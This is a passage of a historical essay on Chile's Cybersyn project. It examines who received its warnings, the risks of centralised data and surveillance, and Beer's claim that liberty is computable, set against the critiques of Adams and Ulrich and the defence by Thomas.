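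### Who received the warnings

The parts of Cybersyn that ran broke the first of Beer's rules. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina uses the project's archived telexes to show what happened when Cyberstride detected a figure outside its accepted range. An employee of ECOM, the state computer company, simultaneously alerted the factory, CORFO's central telex room and Espejo, who worked in CORFO's informatics directorate. The factory's manager therefore had no chance to fix the problem before anyone in Santiago knew.

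There may have been an innocent reason for this, since the software was new and Espejo needed to know whether its warnings made sense. He also had no authority over the factories, so telling him was not the same as telling a manager's boss. The telexes are good evidence of who knew about a problem, but they do not show that CORFO punished a manager or took over a decision as a result. Even so, they undermine Beer's argument, which depended on officials not knowing. CORFO had the warning on the first day, so the agreed delay only determined when it was supposed to act.

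The rule about merged figures was also weaker than it sounded. Every plant sent its own figures to the telex room, where staff prepared them for a central computer. Each plant's figures had to reach Santiago before anyone could merge them, so an official who wanted to see how one mill was doing could ask for that mill's figures.

These were rules of office procedure, which could be changed in an afternoon. An office could warn one more person by sending another telex, or cut a manager's time limit from three weeks to three days by changing a number. Neither change required new equipment or the factory's consent, and the factory might not have found out. Medina writes that Beer tried to build his values into the system, but put many of them into its social and organisational arrangements, which were "not very strong" as safeguards.

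A stronger design would have checked the figures inside each factory and sent Santiago only the problems that the factory had failed to solve. A minister who wanted more data would have had to change the equipment at hundreds of sites. But Chile had too few computers for that design, so factories had to send their figures to the computer in Santiago, which made Cybersyn affordable but also centralised it.

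In practice, the factories' best protection against central control was that managers could ignore the system, and many did. But they could ignore it because the project was weak, and a government could have ended that freedom by making reporting compulsory.

### What the network did, and who else wanted it

The best evidence for Beer's view is how little information the system collected. Nobody could have run a textile mill from Santiago with ten numbers a day, but officials could have used those numbers to put pressure on whoever ran it, a partial but still useful form of control.

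During the October 1972 strike, the telex network made decisions about national priorities more centralised, because Flores's command centre could use it to send out orders. It also made it easier for factories to get fuel and other supplies from one another.

Both uses were fast because they avoided the normal bureaucracy, and Beer saw this as a gain for freedom. He had earlier imagined a "Liberty Machine", a form of government in which offices shared information and acted on it without waiting for permission. Medina objects that Beer never explained how to distinguish bureaucracy from checks and balances, which also slow a government down but can prevent abuse. Speed may be worth the risk in an emergency like the strike, but governing this way permanently requires a good deal of trust in whoever holds power.

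On 1 March 1973, Beer sent Espejo a telex about accusations from Britain and the United States and invitations from Brazil and South Africa. The telex shows that he found the situation embarrassing, and it supports Hanlon's warning that another government could misuse the system. A military government could have bought telex machines, hired programmers and copied the control room while leaving out the workers' committees and the time limits, and the software would have run just as well. Medina concludes that the technology, separated from the organisation Beer imagined around it, could have supported many kinds of government, "including totalitarianism".

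### Watching factories and watching people

The Big Brother comparison is much weaker if it means surveillance of private citizens. The police could not learn from a mill's output who went to a meeting or what they said there. Interventors were more exposed, but most large organisations watch their managers at least that closely.

Beer knew that personal records raised a separate problem. In a 1970 talk to British National Health Service administrators, he proposed electronic health records for every patient. Thomas and van Zwanenberg (2005), in *Stafford Beer in memoriam*, quote him as saying that the problems of confidentiality "can and will be solved". They also report that British doctors openly protested in 1995 and 1996 about the security of a central system that held data on hospital patients, which suggests he was too confident. Cybersyn avoided this problem by not collecting such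 records.

Cyberfolk, a separate proposal by Beer, came closer to monitoring the public. He wanted Chileans to be able to tell the government how they felt at any moment, without waiting for an election. In a handwritten report he described "algedonic meters" on which people would register their satisfaction or dissatisfaction. His son Simon built prototypes and the team tried them on small groups, but the government never introduced them.

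Officials' ability to trace an answer to an individual would have depended on where the system added the answers together. They would have seen only a total if the meters in a neighbourhood were combined first, but if each meter had its own line to a central office, someone there could have recorded which household was unhappy. Even totals can be dangerous when the groups are small, since a government can use a reading from one apartment building or factory to locate its opponents. Beer wanted to give the public more say, but a meter that worked well enough to do this could also have helped a government decide where to send the police.

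### Can liberty be computed?

In the most disputed sentence of his Brighton lecture, Beer said that liberty in general is "a computable function of effectiveness", provided that one knows what the system is meant to achieve. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* breaks this into the claims that freedom can be calculated and that an organisation should limit it by a definite amount to keep the whole stable.

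Suppose, for example, that a textile mill supplies clothing factories that hold ten days' stock of cloth, and that CORFO needs four days to find another supplier. If the mill breaks down, its manager can have six days to repair it before the algedonic signal goes out, and those six days are the manager's effective freedom. A longer limit might leave the clothing factories without cloth, and a shorter one would have CORFO interfere before it needed to.

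However, this answer assumes that the clothing factories must never stop. Suppose the government decides that they can close for a week if this gives the mill's workers time to reorganise production themselves. The manager's limit then rises to thirteen days, although the stock and the suppliers have not changed. Someone has to choose the goal before anyone can calculate how much freedom it allows.

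Beer's wording leaves room for this, since he limited the claim to systems "whose objectives are known". He also admitted that the right balance might not always be computable, though he insisted that it existed. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he revised the formula to make freedom a function of "systemic purpose as perceived". This version is more candid because it implies that somebody has to perceive the purpose, but it is less useful in a political argument, since a mill worker, an interventor and a minister may each perceive a different one.

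A second difficulty is that people value some freedoms even when those freedoms don't make anything work better. A newspaper that attacks the government during a strike may make the country harder to run, but a democracy protects it anyway. If liberty is only a function of effectiveness, that protection lasts only as long as it is useful. The British systems scientist Peter Checkland made a similar complaint in his 1980 review of *The Heart of Enterprise*, which Thomas quotes. Checkland saw the prospect of a "negative utopia" in which units had only as much freedom as was "compatible with systemic cohesion".

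Beer did limit interference, writing in the same book that higher management "should make only that degree of intervention" needed to hold the system together. This resembles the principle of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, that society could interfere with people only when their conduct harmed others, which protects individuals from society as well as from each other. But Beer's test protects the cohesion of the system, which a strike can damage even when the strikers are right.

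### Adams and Ulrich on who sets the goals

John Adams attacked this point in his 1973 review of the Brighton lecture for Science for People. Thomas quotes the review at length. Adams called Beer's model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" and said it applied to a worker and a minister just as it did to "a dog and his trainer". He reduced Beer's formula to the slogan "Liberty is Control" and put it next to Orwell's "War is Peace".

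Adams also compared Beer to B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who believed that governing well meant designing conditions that shaped people's behaviour. The comparison has some merit, because Beer had said in 1969 that a manager should alter a system's structure so that its natural behaviour changed. He meant this as an alternative to giving orders. But if people behave as the designer wants without noticing any orders, they may find it harder to object.

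Adams's best argument was that Chile's crisis was about who should control the country, and that Beer was offering one of the contenders a tool for strengthening its control. Beer's formula required known objectives, and Chileans did not agree on any. The government saw the truck owners' strike as a disturbance to overcome, but the owners were striking because of the government's objectives, and a theory of stability offers no way to decide which side was right.

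The rest of the review was less fair. Adams thought that Beer and Allende considered a dispute about objectives "a remote possibility". But Allende can hardly have missed the dispute, since he had stood for election against determined opponents and openly said that his government would favour people who lived by their own work. The word "tyranny" was also wrong, because Cybersyn's engineers could not even get factory managers to send their figures on time.

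The systems theorist Werner Ulrich made a more careful version of the argument in 1981, in "A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason". Thomas explains that Ulrich distinguished intrinsic control, in which an organisation keeps itself stable without an outside controller, from intrinsic motivation, in which its members also choose their own purposes and take responsibility for them. In Ulrich's view, the Viable System Model provided only intrinsic control. It let a factory decide how to meet its production target, but did not address who had set the target or whether the workers wanted it.

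Ulrich concluded that Cybersyn's built-in purpose was efficient production and that it "helped" workers to become better tools of industry. He considered this "closer to" what he called "managerial fascism", even though the government's larger aim was democratic socialism. The label is excessive, since nobody used Cybersyn to force Chileans to work, but the factories' experience supports his underlying argument. The engineers mostly asked managers what to measure, and the figures they chose were about production and attendance. Espejo had already warned Beer, eight years before Ulrich's criticism, that cybernetics might neglect power.

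### Thomas's defence of Beer

Thomas argues that Beer's critics used the word "freedom" too loosely. He borrows a distinction from the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, who compared a person's freedom to a space in which to move. One can ask how many obstacles the space contains, how large it is, and who set its boundaries, and the answers can conflict. A prisoner may be able to do anything he likes in a small cell, and a well-fed citizen of a planned society may have many options but no say in the plan.

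On obstacles, Thomas thinks Beer has a good answer. Under Ashby's law, people can get what they want only if the system serving them can respond in enough ways. Thomas gives the example of a conference delegate who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch. She gets both only if the caterers have both and she can tell them which she wants. Somebody has to organise this, so a certain kind of control makes her freer. The telex network did something similar for an interventor who needed fuel. This is a fair reply to Adams's slogan, which rests on the assumption that more control always means less liberty.

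The number of choices open to people matters for Ulrich's complaint that Cybersyn only made workers more productive. Popular Unity's 1969 programme estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Someone without food or housing has few real choices, so a government that increases production can increase freedom. Thomas is right that Ulrich gave this too little weight. But Beer said he wanted workers to help choose the goals, and the need for more production does not explain why they could not do so while producing more.

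The defence is weakest on who sets the system's boundaries. Thomas replies that the Viable System Model is a scientific description and therefore "value-free", so it can't be blamed for how a government uses it. But Thomas thereby gives up much of what Beer claimed at Brighton. If the model is neutral between a democracy and a dictatorship, using it does not make a country freer, and Beer could not call it a liberty machine. Thomas also doubts that anyone could test the model on a whole society, which makes it harder to treat as established science.

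He then turns from the model to the government that used it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a state is free if its citizens can change their government without bloodshed. Allende passes this test easily. He sat in the Senate for twenty-five years and lost three presidential elections before he won one. Medina also describes him as committed to election results, the rule of law, and freedom of speech and the press. This answers the charge that Beer was working for a tyrant.

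Allende's good character does not answer Hanlon, who was worried about the next government. Popper also wanted to replace the question "Who should rule?" with another, which Thomas quotes: how can people organise their institutions so that bad rulers cannot do "too much damage"? A worse successor to Allende would have found every factory's figures already in Santiago, and could have removed Beer's safeguards by changing the office rules.
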